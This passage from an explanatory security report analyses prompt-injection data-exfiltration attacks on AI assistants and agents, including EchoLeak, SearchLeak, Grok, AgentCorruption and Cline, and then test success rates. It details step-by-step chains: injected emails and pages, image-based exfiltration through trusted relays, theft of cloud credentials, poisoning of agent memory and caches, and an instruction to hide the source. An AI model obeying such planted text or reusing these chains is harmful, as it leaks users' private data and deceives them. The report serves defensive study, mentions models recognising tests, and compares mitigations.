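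| An image in an answer | The browser loads it without a click | Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 |
| A web search | The search tool also accepts addresses, so a query can reach the attacker's site | Notion, 2025 |
| An email to the user's own inbox | Images in the email load when the user opens it | Microsoft Copilot Cowork, 2026 |
| A file upload | The agent uploads files to a permitted service, using the attacker's key | Claude Cowork, 2026 |
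| A proposed code change | Anyone can read it on a public project | GitHub's MCP server, 2025 |

A model can leak a secret through the order of its requests, even if no single request contains the secret. Claude's browsing tool refused to open addresses that Claude had put together itself, so an attacker couldn't have Claude add stolen text to one. But the tool could follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul exploited this with a website that had a separate link for each letter. Text on the site claimed that AI assistants had to identify their user by following the links that spelled the user's name, one letter at a time. Paul could read the name from the order of Claude's requests, and he also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

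### Comparison with conventional exfiltration

Conventional intruders usually control the program or account that sends the data. The Salesloft Drift thieves, for example, used stolen tokens to export customer records in bulk. If a network blocks ordinary file transfers, intruders may hide the data in traffic that the network has to allow, such as DNS lookups, which computers use to find the numerical address behind a website's name. Malware can look up a name that begins with a piece of stolen data and ends in the attacker's domain, and the lookup reaches the attacker's server.

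AI products can also have hidden channels of this kind. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports one in the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. eSecurity Planet's *Check Point Research Reveals ChatGPT Data Exfiltration Flaw* identifies the channel as DNS. A single malicious prompt could start leaking the user's messages and uploaded files. The channel was conventional, but the attacker used a prompt where an ordinary intruder would have needed malware.

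A web address can often carry no more than a few thousand characters, much less than a file transfer, so it is a poor way to steal a whole mailbox. But an attacker can instruct the model to pick out and send the most sensitive item without knowing what it is or where the organisation keeps it, and one password may be enough to begin a conventional intrusion. The request may also come from the user's own browser and go to a service the organisation trusts, so a monitor that looks for large uploads or unfamiliar destinations would probably miss it.

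### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak used such a request to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim's account of the attack, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a case study based largely on that account.

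Only an organisation's employees can use its Copilot, so the attacker began by emailing one of them. Microsoft's classifiers were supposed to stop prompt injections before they reached the model, but Aim's email got past them because it addressed its instructions to the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Many legitimate emails also contain requests to find or send something, so a stricter classifier might have blocked those too.

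The attack took effect only when Copilot retrieved the email in response to the employee's question. The attacker didn't know what the question would be, so Aim wrote a long email with many sections, each presented as a complete guide to a common topic, such as staff induction or leave of absence. The same instructions followed every heading. If the system divided the email into pieces before indexing it, each piece could match a different question.

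PoisonedRAG copied a particular question to get its text retrieved, but this method only required guessing the topics. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for various topics but doesn't say how often.

Aim had also considered changing random characters in each copy, which might move the copies apart in the search index while leaving them readable to the model. In a test on one of OpenAI's embedding models, such changes lowered a text's similarity with the original to as low as 0.7, less than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". But Aim didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so it settled for the headings.

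Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the attacker's text shared a context window with the employee's private material. The email told its reader to take "THE MOST sensitive secret" from the context and put it in a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" because text from outside the organisation led the model to use data that the email's sender had no right to see. Copilot was a confused deputy, since it used its own access on the attacker's behalf. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, doubts that the pattern needs a new name and says that a dozen products had already leaked data in similar ways.

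Microsoft's filter was supposed to remove links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. Copilot wrote them in Markdown, a simple notation that chat programs turn into formatted text, links and images. In Markdown, a writer can put a link's address directly after its text, or put a label there and give the address on a separate line. The filter missed the labelled form, so the attacker could steal the secret if the employee clicked the link.

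Aim then used the labelled form for an image, which doesn't need a click. The filter missed that too, and the employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. Copilot's content security policy, which lists the sites from which a web page may load images, blocked it because the attacker's site was not on the list.

The list did include many of Microsoft's own services, so Aim searched them for one that would pass on a request. It found a function in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but this worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A similar function in Teams needed no invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Microsoft's server requested the attacker's address, which contained the secret. The secret appeared in the attacker's log.

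Willison describes the Teams function as an open redirect, which would send the browser itself to the attacker's site. Ravia reports that the browser would not follow redirects when loading an image, which makes it more likely that a server made the request. Reddy and Gujral likewise classify this step as server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets someone else's server to make a request.

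The email also told its recipient never to mention it, "for compliance reasons", and Copilot did not cite it as a source. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

| Step | What it got past | Type of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The email gives the model instructions | The injection classifier | AI-specific |
| Copilot retrieves the email for a later question | Nothing, because outside and internal text shared one context window | AI-specific |
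| The model puts a secret in a web address | Access checks, because the employee may read the secret | AI-specific |
| The labelled link or image stays in the answer | The link filter | Old: an incomplete filter |
| The browser loads the image | The need for a click | Old: normal browser behaviour |
| Teams requests the attacker's address | The list of permitted sites | Old: server-side request forgery |
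| Copilot omits the email from its sources | The employee's chance to notice | AI-specific |

The division is not perfectly sharp. Reddy and Gujral match most of the steps to both a list of AI risks and an older list of web risks, and hidden instructions count as injection on both lists. But Microsoft could have fixed the link filter and the Teams function without changing the model.

Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak. It first tried in April and found further problems in May, according to Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025). Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, and Aim knew of no affected customers. Reddy and Gujral also mention changes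 that removed labelled links and embedded images from content coming from outside, and reported options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

### The lethal trifecta

Five days after Aim's publication, Willison used the name "lethal trifecta" for three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker can control
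- an outward channel that could carry the data to the attacker

GitHub's MCP server combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, as the Pac-Man demonstration showed. Users can also create this combination by connecting tools that are harmless separately, and then no single supplier can fix it. If Willison is right, removing any one of the three should have stopped EchoLeak.

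If Copilot's context window had held no private data, the email could still have made the browser contact the attacker's server, but the request would have contained nothing worth stealing. Microsoft would have had to remove the employee's files and mail, the chat history, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Without any of this, an assistant would be of little use for questions about the company's work.

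Preventing Copilot from retrieving untrusted content, in this case messages from outside the organisation, would have stopped the attack earlier because the model would not have read the email. But then Copilot couldn't have told an employee what a customer or supplier had written. Outside text would also be hard to keep out, since a colleague might paste part of an outside email into an internal report.

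Without an outward channel, Copilot would still have retrieved the email and picked out a secret, but it would have shown that secret only to an employee who was already allowed to see it. Willison considers the channel usually the easiest of the three to remove, because an assistant that can't load outside images or open arbitrary addresses can still do most of its work. Removing it prevents theft, but the attacker could still have used the email to give the employee a false answer.

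The test supports Willison's account, but it also shows how hard it can be to remove the channel. Microsoft had already tried to close it with a link filter and a list of permitted sites, and Aim found a gap in each. To remove the channel completely, a company has to ensure that no output can reach the attacker by any route, including through servers the company trusts.

### SearchLeak: the same kind of exit a year later

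In June 2026, the data security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes a similar attack on Copilot's enterprise search. The attack began with a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The address contained what looked like a search term, but Copilot treated it as a prompt and ran it as soon as the page opened. The "Summarize with AI" buttons relied on the same kind of link.

The victim only had to click the link once and didn't have to type anything or approve any further action. The prompt instructed Copilot to find an email and put its subject line in the address of an image. Subject lines can be valuable because some services put login codes in them. Varonis says the same method could reach calendar entries and company files that the victim was allowed to open.

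Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web code in an answer into harmless text. But it ran only after Copilot had finished writing, and the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so the browser requested the image before the safeguard took effect. This is a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

The content security policy still prevented the browser from contacting the attacker directly, so the image address pointed to Bing. When Bing searches for pictures similar to one on the web, its server fetches that picture from whatever address it receives. Here it fetched the attacker's address, which included the email title. Bing had been on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published a year earlier. Data could therefore still leave through another permitted service after the function in Teams was fixed.

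Varonis treats the prompt in the link as the AI-specific part of SearchLeak and describes the race condition and Bing's server request as old web weaknesses. The attack also had all three parts of the lethal trifecta, with the untrusted content in the link. Keeping outside email away from Copilot would therefore have stopped EchoLeak but not SearchLeak.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw as critical, although its numerical score is 6.5 out of 10. Microsoft had fully fixed the problem on its own servers by the time it published this record on 4 June, and it recorded no exploitation.

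### The Grok chat leak

In August 2026, the AI security company Adversa AI published an attack on xAI's chatbot Grok that needed neither an image nor a relay. According to *Zero-click Grok data theft*, the user only had to ask Grok to summarise a web page the attacker had prepared.

The page contained encrypted text, the material needed to derive the key, and a request to decrypt it. The encrypted text is only scrambled characters to a filter that scans the page. Grok decrypted it in its code execution environment, so the attacker's instructions reached the model as the output of its own program. Adversa argues that models trust such output more than text from a web page. That would fit earlier findings that a model can misjudge the source of a text, although Adversa's demonstration doesn't isolate the cause.

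The decrypted instructions told Grok to build a second "key", which was really a template for private data, and open an address containing it. Grok filled the template with the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and prompts from the conversation. It then sent the data to the attacker by opening the address, without asking for confirmation or showing a warning. In Adversa's example, the conversation included information about the user's health.

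Adversa calls this a "zero-click" attack, but it requires more from the victim than EchoLeak did. The Grok user has to choose the attacker's page, while the Copilot user could ask an ordinary question without knowing that the email existed. Adversa gives no success rate for Grok and sells software that it says blocks this kind of attack, but its demonstration on the live product is good evidence that the path worked.

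xAI acknowledged Adversa's report of 3 June but gave no date for a fix, and it didn't answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. Adversa could still reproduce the leak on 19 August. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* also described it as working at the time of publication. Grok had leaked chats before, when Embrace The Red got its iPhone app to load images from an outside server. Grok's web version did not have that earlier flaw.

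Adversa also tried the encryption method on Google's Gemini. It got Gemini to produce instructions for an incendiary weapon, which the safety filters would normally have blocked. But the data theft failed because Gemini's code environment can't reach outside websites, according to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* (2026). The two products differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Still, the result matches the lethal trifecta, which predicts that data theft will fail when an attacker can influence the model but has no way to send data out.

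### An exit outside the model's control

According to Willison, suppliers have usually responded to these attacks by blocking the specific route that researchers reported. OpenAI went further in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outbound requests in general. The setting is meant to keep prompt injections from sending anything out, but it doesn't stop them from reaching the model.

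Check Point then found a way around Lockdown Mode. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that ChatGPT can display a preview of a web page inside a conversation. The preview runs in a restricted area, and ChatGPT blocked it from opening new windows directly. But a second frame inside the preview could still open one, and the restrictions didn't apply to the new window.

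A flaw in how the ChatGPT application handled pop-up windows could let an attacker steal chats through a crafted prompt, a malicious custom version of ChatGPT or a shared conversation. In the desktop app, the theft could happen without a click. Training the model to resist prompt injection would not have removed the flaw, because it was in the application. OpenAI fixed it on 18 September 2026.

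## How do AI steps and conventional steps combine in one attack?

In EchoLeak, the model picked out a secret, and the attacker used conventional web weaknesses to extract it. Other attacks stop using the model much earlier. For example, one message can get an agent to hand over a credential, and the attacker can then continue as a conventional intruder. An attack can also begin with a conventional weakness and end with control of an agent.

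### AgentCorruption: from one chat to a whole region

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running AI agents in Amazon's cloud, AWS. On 8 October 2026, Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents, published an attack on it called AgentCorruption. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that anyone who could chat with one public agent could get that agent's AWS credentials with a single message. Those credentials gave access to every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region. An attacker could therefore use a customer support chatbot to reach internal agents that customers were never supposed to reach.

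The credentials came from the metadata service, a common cloud feature. A program in the cloud usually needs a credential to call other services, such as a database. To get one, it sends a request to a fixed address that works only from inside its own machine, and the metadata service returns temporary keys for the program's cloud role. Developers therefore don't have to store a permanent key with the program, where anyone who copied the program would have it.

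The original version of the service doesn't require a password because it relies on its address being reachable only from inside the machine. That becomes a problem when a program inside the machine makes web requests for strangers. Cloud teams have long known this as a danger of server-side request forgery, the weakness that EchoLeak exploited in Teams. An agent with a web tool creates the same danger without a coding mistake, because it is designed to make requests that people ask for.

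AgentCore runs each agent in a separate microVM, a small simulated computer with its own metadata service. Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with Strands, a toolkit for writing agents, and gave it the toolkit's standard web request tool. In the chat, they asked the agent to fetch the microVM's metadata and send it to their server, and it did. The attack also worked with a tool for running commands. Zenity concluded that "the isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level", so removing the web tool would not have stopped the attack if another tool could send traffic out.

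The researchers attacked an agent they had built themselves, so their test shows that the platform allowed the theft, but not how many companies' public agents would have complied with the request.

The stolen keys also worked outside AWS's platform, on the researchers' own computer. Sonrai Security's earlier *Sandboxed to Compromised* described why this matters for AgentCore's code interpreter, an isolated environment where agents run code. The interpreter could reach Amazon's storage service but not most other AWS services, so many of its role's permissions were useless inside it. But someone who took the role's keys out of the interpreter could use those permissions from elsewhere, because restricting a sandbox's network traffic doesn't restrict its role.

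### What the default role allowed

A thief could do anything the role allowed, and AWS's default role covered AgentCore resources throughout the region, not just the agent it belonged to. Cornelißen lists the permissions that Zenity used.

| Permission | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|
| `logs:DescribeLogGroups` | Listed all the agents in the region and the identifiers of their memories |
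| Read access to all container repositories | Downloaded the packaged software of every agent, including its source code |
| `InvokeAgentRuntime` | Called internal agents that were never meant to be public |
| `ListActors`, `ListSessions`, `ListEvents` | Read private conversations of all users |
| `CreateEvent`, `DeleteEvent` | Changed conversation histories and long-term memory |
| `GetSecretValue`, `GetResourceApiKey` | Retrieved keys and OAuth secrets for connected services |

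The first permission only lists the names of logs, but those names showed which agents existed, and an intruder needs to know that before calling the agents or reading their memories. The last row extends the attack beyond AgentCore, because a key for a connected service may work without any further use of AWS.

The researchers took these actions by sending ordinary requests to AWS, which checked the role's permissions and accepted them. They didn't have to persuade a model. Neither did the Salesloft Drift thieves when they queried customers' systems directly with stolen tokens.

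The attack ended with AI-specific steps again. The researchers wrote entries into other agents' long-term memory, instructing each agent to open a page the researchers controlled before every answer and follow the instructions there. The temporary keys expire after some hours, but the poisoned memory remains, as it did in the ZombAI attack on ChatGPT. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) adds that the planted instructions could keep forwarding users' conversations after the attacker's original access ended.

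| Step | What the attacker gains | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A chat message gets the agent to request its metadata | Foothold | AI-specific |
| The metadata service returns temporary keys | Credential theft | Conventional |
| The agent sends the keys to an outside server | Exfiltration | AI-specific, through an open network route |
| The attacker uses the keys, which cover the whole region | Privilege escalation | Conventional |
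| The attacker reads other agents' code, conversations and secrets | Lateral movement, more credentials | Conventional |
| The attacker writes to other agents' memory | Persistence | Conventional write, AI-specific effect |
| The agents fetch new instructions before each answer | Command and control | AI-specific |

The attacker used a valid credential to write the memory entries directly, so the entries would have bypassed any chat filters when they were added. The attack still depended on the agents following them.

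### Amazon's response, and what Unit 42 had already found

Zenity reported the credential theft and the role's broad permissions separately. AWS dealt with the credential theft much sooner, according to Cornelißen's timeline, which is based on Zenity's account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports the access to the metadata service |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports the broad default role |
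| 14 February | AgentCore moves to a stricter version of the metadata service, IMDSv2, for all newly deployed agents |
| 25 February | AWS tells Zenity that it is working on the cause; the default role is unchanged |
| 12 April | AWS closes the first report as "informative" |
| 22 June | Zenity checks again and finds the role's rights unchanged |
| 29 September | Zenity finds the role much narrower |
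| 8 October | Zenity publishes the attack |

IMDSv2 requires a program to use a particular type of request to get a session token, then include the token when it asks for the keys. Many web tools can only open an address, so they fail at the first request. According to Spcnet.it, this makes the theft much harder. But an agent that can run commands, or choose a request's type and headers, could in principle still carry out both steps.

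The later change limited what a thief could do with the keys. By 29 September, the default role could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve secrets from AWS's Secrets Manager, and AWS had narrowed other rights. Zenity doesn't know when AWS made the change between its two checks. The broad role therefore remained the default for at least five months after Zenity reported it, and possibly for more than eight.

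AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability. A spokesperson told CSO Online and The Next Web that the research described "expected and documented behavior". That defence is reasonable for the metadata service, which is supposed to give an agent's software the keys for its role. It is weaker for the role itself, because a support chatbot doesn't normally need to read every other agent's conversations. AWS later removed that permission from the default.

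Unit 42 had already traced the problem to AWS's starter toolkit, a command-line tool that automatically creates an agent's software package, the environment it runs in and its execution role. Unit 42 found that these roles gave broad privileges across the AWS account instead of access to individual resources, and called the result "Agent God Mode". In its view, the default favoured easy deployment over least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the rights it needs.

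According to Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore*, such a role could read or write any agent's memory, call any agent, and run code through any code interpreter, including another agent's. Mitigant reports that AWS's documentation now describes the automatically created roles as intended for development and testing. But a company that had already deployed an agent with the toolkit may not have read the new wording, and changing a default doesn't necessarily change the roles that customers created earlier.

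Unit 42's companion investigation, *Cracks in the Bedrock*, found a conventional way to get the same keys. According to zabuqasem's summary, AgentCore's metadata service didn't require session tokens, so an ordinary server-side request forgery flaw in an agent's software could have exposed the keys. Unit 42 also found that the code interpreter's sandbox mode, which AWS advertised as completely isolated, allowed DNS lookups. Attackers could use these lookups to send data out and instructions in, much like the hidden channel that Check Point found in ChatGPT.

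AWS had fixed the main problems by the time Zenity published, and Spcnet.it knew of no real attacker who had used AgentCorruption.

### Cline: from an issue title to a software release

Cline is an AI coding tool that developers install on their computers. Its GitHub project used an AI agent to sort incoming issues. On 9 February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed an attack path from an issue's title to the secrets Cline used to publish its software. On 17 February, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline. The link between Khan's path and the later attack is less certain than accounts often suggest.

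Cline's triage agent ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs called workflows. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, any GitHub user could start the triage workflow by opening an issue. The workflow then gave the issue to Anthropic's Claude, which could run commands and write and edit files.

Khan found that a crafted issue title could trick Claude into using npm to install a package from an attacker's copy of the project. Willison (2026) explains that such a package can include a "preinstall" script, which npm runs automatically. The attacker's code would then run inside the workflow, and the attack could continue without the model.

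This foothold was of little use by itself because the triage workflow didn't have the secrets for publishing releases. A different workflow, which published a new version every night, did have them. The two workflows shared a cache, although neither called the other.

A cache stores files so that a workflow doesn't have to download them on every run. Each entry has a key, and a workflow that looks up that key gets the stored files. In Cline's case, both workflows built the key from the operating system and a fingerprint of the list of required packages, so they looked for the same entry, which contained third-party code.

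The attacker couldn't add a second entry under that key, so Khan's method first removed the genuine one. GitHub deletes cached files when the total exceeds 10 gigabytes. Cacheract, a program Khan wrote, fills the cache with about 11 gigabytes of junk to force this deletion, then stores new files containing code that steals secrets. The next nightly release would load those files and run them with access to the publishing secrets. SafeDep says the attacker could have obtained credentials for npm and for two marketplaces for code editor extensions.

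| Step in the path Khan described | Type |
|---|---|
| An outsider puts instructions in an issue title | AI-specific |
| Claude installs the attacker's package | AI-specific |
| npm runs the package's script | Conventional: normal installer behaviour |
| The script replaces the shared cache | Conventional: cache poisoning |
| The release workflow loads the poisoned files | Conventional: lateral movement |
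| The files steal the publishing secrets | Conventional: credential theft and exfiltration |
| The attacker publishes a release with them | Conventional: supply-chain attack |

An agent's own credentials usually indicate how much harm it can cause, as with the powerful role held by the hijacked agent in AgentCorruption. Cline's triage agent had no publishing secrets, but it could still cause harm because it could change something that a more powerful workflow trusted. An administrator who examined only the agent's permissions might have thought it safe.

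### What the Cline attacker actually did

The unauthorised release, version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, was available on npm for about eight hours, from 3:26 to 11:30 a.m. Pacific time. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the release installed OpenClaw on the computer of every developer who updated during that period. OpenClaw, the personal agent from the laboratory worm tests, is legitimate software, so a scan for known malware might not have flagged it.

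Snyk says that the unknown attacker exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed, but SafeDep says that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the npm token. The timing and target fit Khan's path, since the release came eight days after the disclosure and the nightly workflow held an npm token. But someone who stole the token another way could have published the same release.

The release is therefore firm evidence of a conventional supply-chain attack on an AI product, and weaker evidence that prompt injection began it. If Snyk is right, an issue title eventually led to software being installed on developers' computers. Those developers only had to update a tool they already trusted, and didn't need to use the triage agent or read the issue.

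Cline's users also had a different clean-up problem from Cline's. New credentials would stop the thief from publishing again, and deprecating version 2.3.0 warned people not to install it, but neither step would remove OpenClaw from computers that already had the update.

### When the conventional step comes first

In a July 2026 flaw in ChatGPT's Agent Builder, the conventional step came first. An ordinary web weakness let a link create a connected agent, meaning one with access to other services. The attack began by creating a new agent with authority, rather than by persuading an existing model to misuse the authority it already had. Whoever sets up an agent can normally also write its instructions. If a link can set those too, the attacker's text starts much higher in the instruction hierarchy than text in a planted document.

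AgentCore can also be attacked by conventional means. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* reports that a single AWS permission was enough to read the credentials of any AgentCore execution role. An intruder who has stolen an employee's account with that permission could get the credentials without going through the agent or its model. BeyondTrust found the problem across the platform because the code interpreter and the browser tool, like the agents, make the role's credentials available from a metadata service inside the microVM.

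Attackers can also get AWS credentials through software flaws. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported two in the AgentCore development kit that could let attackers run commands in AI sandboxes and reach those credentials. Spcnet.it found entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for related flaws in the starter toolkit, but none for AgentCorruption. That fits AWS's position that AgentCorruption involved no vulnerability, but the attacker gets the same kind of credential in both cases.

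A better-trained model therefore helps defend only one of the several ways an attacker can get the role. An attacker who gets it through a stolen account or a software flaw can still read the other agents' conversations and poison their memories.

### Where each attack could have failed

| Attack | Protection at the AI step | Protection at the conventional step |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCorruption | The model refuses to fetch or send its credentials | The agent's tools can't reach the metadata service, or the role covers only one agent |
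| Cline, as Khan described it | Strangers can't start the triage agent, or it can't run commands | The release workflow doesn't load files that the triage workflow can change |
| ChatGPT Agent Builder | Little at the first step, because the application creates the agent | The application checks that the user meant to create an agent |

A refusal from the model would have stopped AgentCorruption at once, but relying on refusals means the model must recognise every version of the request. In a public chat, attackers can see the replies and reword the request as often as they like. A network rule that blocks the agent's tools from reaching the metadata service works however the request is worded. The software that runs the agent may need the keys that service provides, but a tool that fetches web pages for customers doesn't.

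The narrow role would have taken effect later in the attack and against more kinds of attacker. Cornelißen notes that if each agent had its own role, a compromised agent would expose only itself. That could still be serious for a support chatbot with thousands of customers' conversations in its memory. But the attacker couldn't use the chatbot's keys to reach the personnel or finance agent, whether they got those keys through a prompt, a flaw in the development kit or a stolen account.

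Cline could have limited the attack at the AI step simply by not giving Claude permission to run commands. An agent that sorts bug reports only has to read them and perhaps add a label. Without that permission, Claude could still have followed the text in the title and applied the wrong label, but it couldn't have installed the attacker's package.

Separating the caches would have stopped the same path a few steps later and would also have protected the release from an attacker who got into the triage workflow through a conventional flaw. Shorter-lived publishing credentials would have helped less against Khan's method than they might seem to, because the poisoned files would have run inside the release workflow while its credentials were valid.

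These measures take more work than using the default settings. Someone has to decide what each agent needs, write a role for it and update the role when the agent's job changes. Spcnet.it compares AgentCore's broad role to the "provisional" ones that cloud teams create to get a service running and then never narrow. AWS may be making this easier. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents at its re:Invent conference, along with rule checks on agents. Administrators will still have to choose narrow rights for each identity.

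## How reliable are these attacks, and how often do real attackers use them?

AgentCorruption and the path Khan described for Cline both begin with a model doing what a stranger asks, and a model may comply on one run and refuse on the next. Many software exploits are more predictable. If a website builds its database queries carelessly, the same SQL injection will work every time until someone fixes the code. Some exploits, such as those that rely on a race condition, sometimes fail, but an attacker can often practise on a copy of the same product.

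An injected instruction is less predictable partly because language models usually choose each token with some randomness, so identical input can produce different output. The input also usually varies, since the user's question and the other retrieved documents change between sessions. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted.

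### Repeated attempts and chains of steps

Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 2% chance per attempt and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Adding steps to a path, by contrast, lowers its success rate. Suppose a system retrieves a planted email 60% of the time, the model follows the instructions in a retrieved email 50% of the time, and the stolen data then gets out 80% of the time. The whole path works 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24% of the time. If a defender gets the model to follow those instructions only 5% of the time and changes nothing else, the path works 2.4% of the time.

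Real attempts are not independent, because whatever made one fail often makes the next fail too. Suppose an attack works 4% of the time on half of all agents and never on the other half. The average success rate per attempt is still 2%, but an attacker who picks one agent and tries 100 times now has only a 49% chance of success, because the attack cannot work on half of the agents.

Published tests show the same effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how the 2025 Anthropic model performed when the security company Gray Swan tested it with strong attacks. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document on that model's abilities and safety tests. The last column of the table below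 applies the formula to each model's single-attempt rate. The tests differed, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Success after repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% (100 attempts) | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% (15 attempts) | 38% |

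The formula overestimated the attacker's chances every time. It could also underestimate them when an attacker can see why an attempt failed and write a better one. Outside the laboratory, though, attackers often get little feedback, and Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

Because the steps of a path can also affect each other, multiplying their success rates gives the right answer only if each rate was measured in cases where the earlier steps had succeeded. If a text has already led a model to open a private file, the model evidently hasn't treated it as hostile, so the text's next instruction may be more likely than average to succeed. But an attack that spreads its instructions over many stages fails if the agent meets them in the wrong order or makes a mistake, as Zhao and colleagues explain.

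### Results from the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives results for several settings, including a test using 1,130 attacks from a competition that Gray Swan ran with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several AI developers. Across 28 scenarios, the attacks tried to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data or send money. Without extra safeguards, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. The organisers had chosen attacks that worked on several models, but nobody had adapted them to Opus 5.

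Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through practice. Shade practised for the coding test on the same scenarios against earlier models, but for the computer-use test it practised directly on the test cases. The safeguards in this table are probes, which check each tool result for signs of an injected instruction before the model acts on it. The figures are for Opus 5 with extended thinking, so it reasoned at length before acting.

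| Setting | Successful attempts, no extra safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |

In the coding test, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Without safeguards, about 45 of those 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded, and they fell in 13 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the successes would probably have been spread across about 27. A few scenarios were therefore much more vulnerable than the average. Counts this small also vary by chance. Against Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, Shade succeeded in eight scenarios without probes and 11 with them, although the probes are unlikely to have made the model more vulnerable.

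The setting can matter as much as the model. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but with a graphical interface, safeguards only reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Safeguards were much more effective for the browser agent of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, where they reduced the success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, as VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's May 2026 card.

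The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no browser-based prompt injection succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. This limit assumes that the scenarios and attacks tested resemble what the agent will meet in use.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The Opus 5 figures are probably a fair guide to how Opus 5.5 performs on the same tests, but they don't cover every way of misleading it.

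OpenAI reports results for direct and indirect injection separately, and indirect injection is the form that matters for an email assistant. In its August update for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October results for the newer GPT-6 Sol, in which 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones succeeded. The drop from 3.77% to 2.87% shows progress only if OpenAI used equally difficult attacks both times.

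OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. The system card highlights that Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* do not include a prompt injection result, but they do mention that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than in ordinary use, so a good score from such a model is weaker evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the previous version, similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

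Less evidence is available for Google's models. VentureBeat notes that Google's model card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute success rates. The security company PromptArmor describes its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only one known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model resists most existing tests but isn't immune. But PromptArmor benefits from having the benchmark that no model can beat, and one success isn't enough to calculate a success rate.

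### Why the scores don't make a league table

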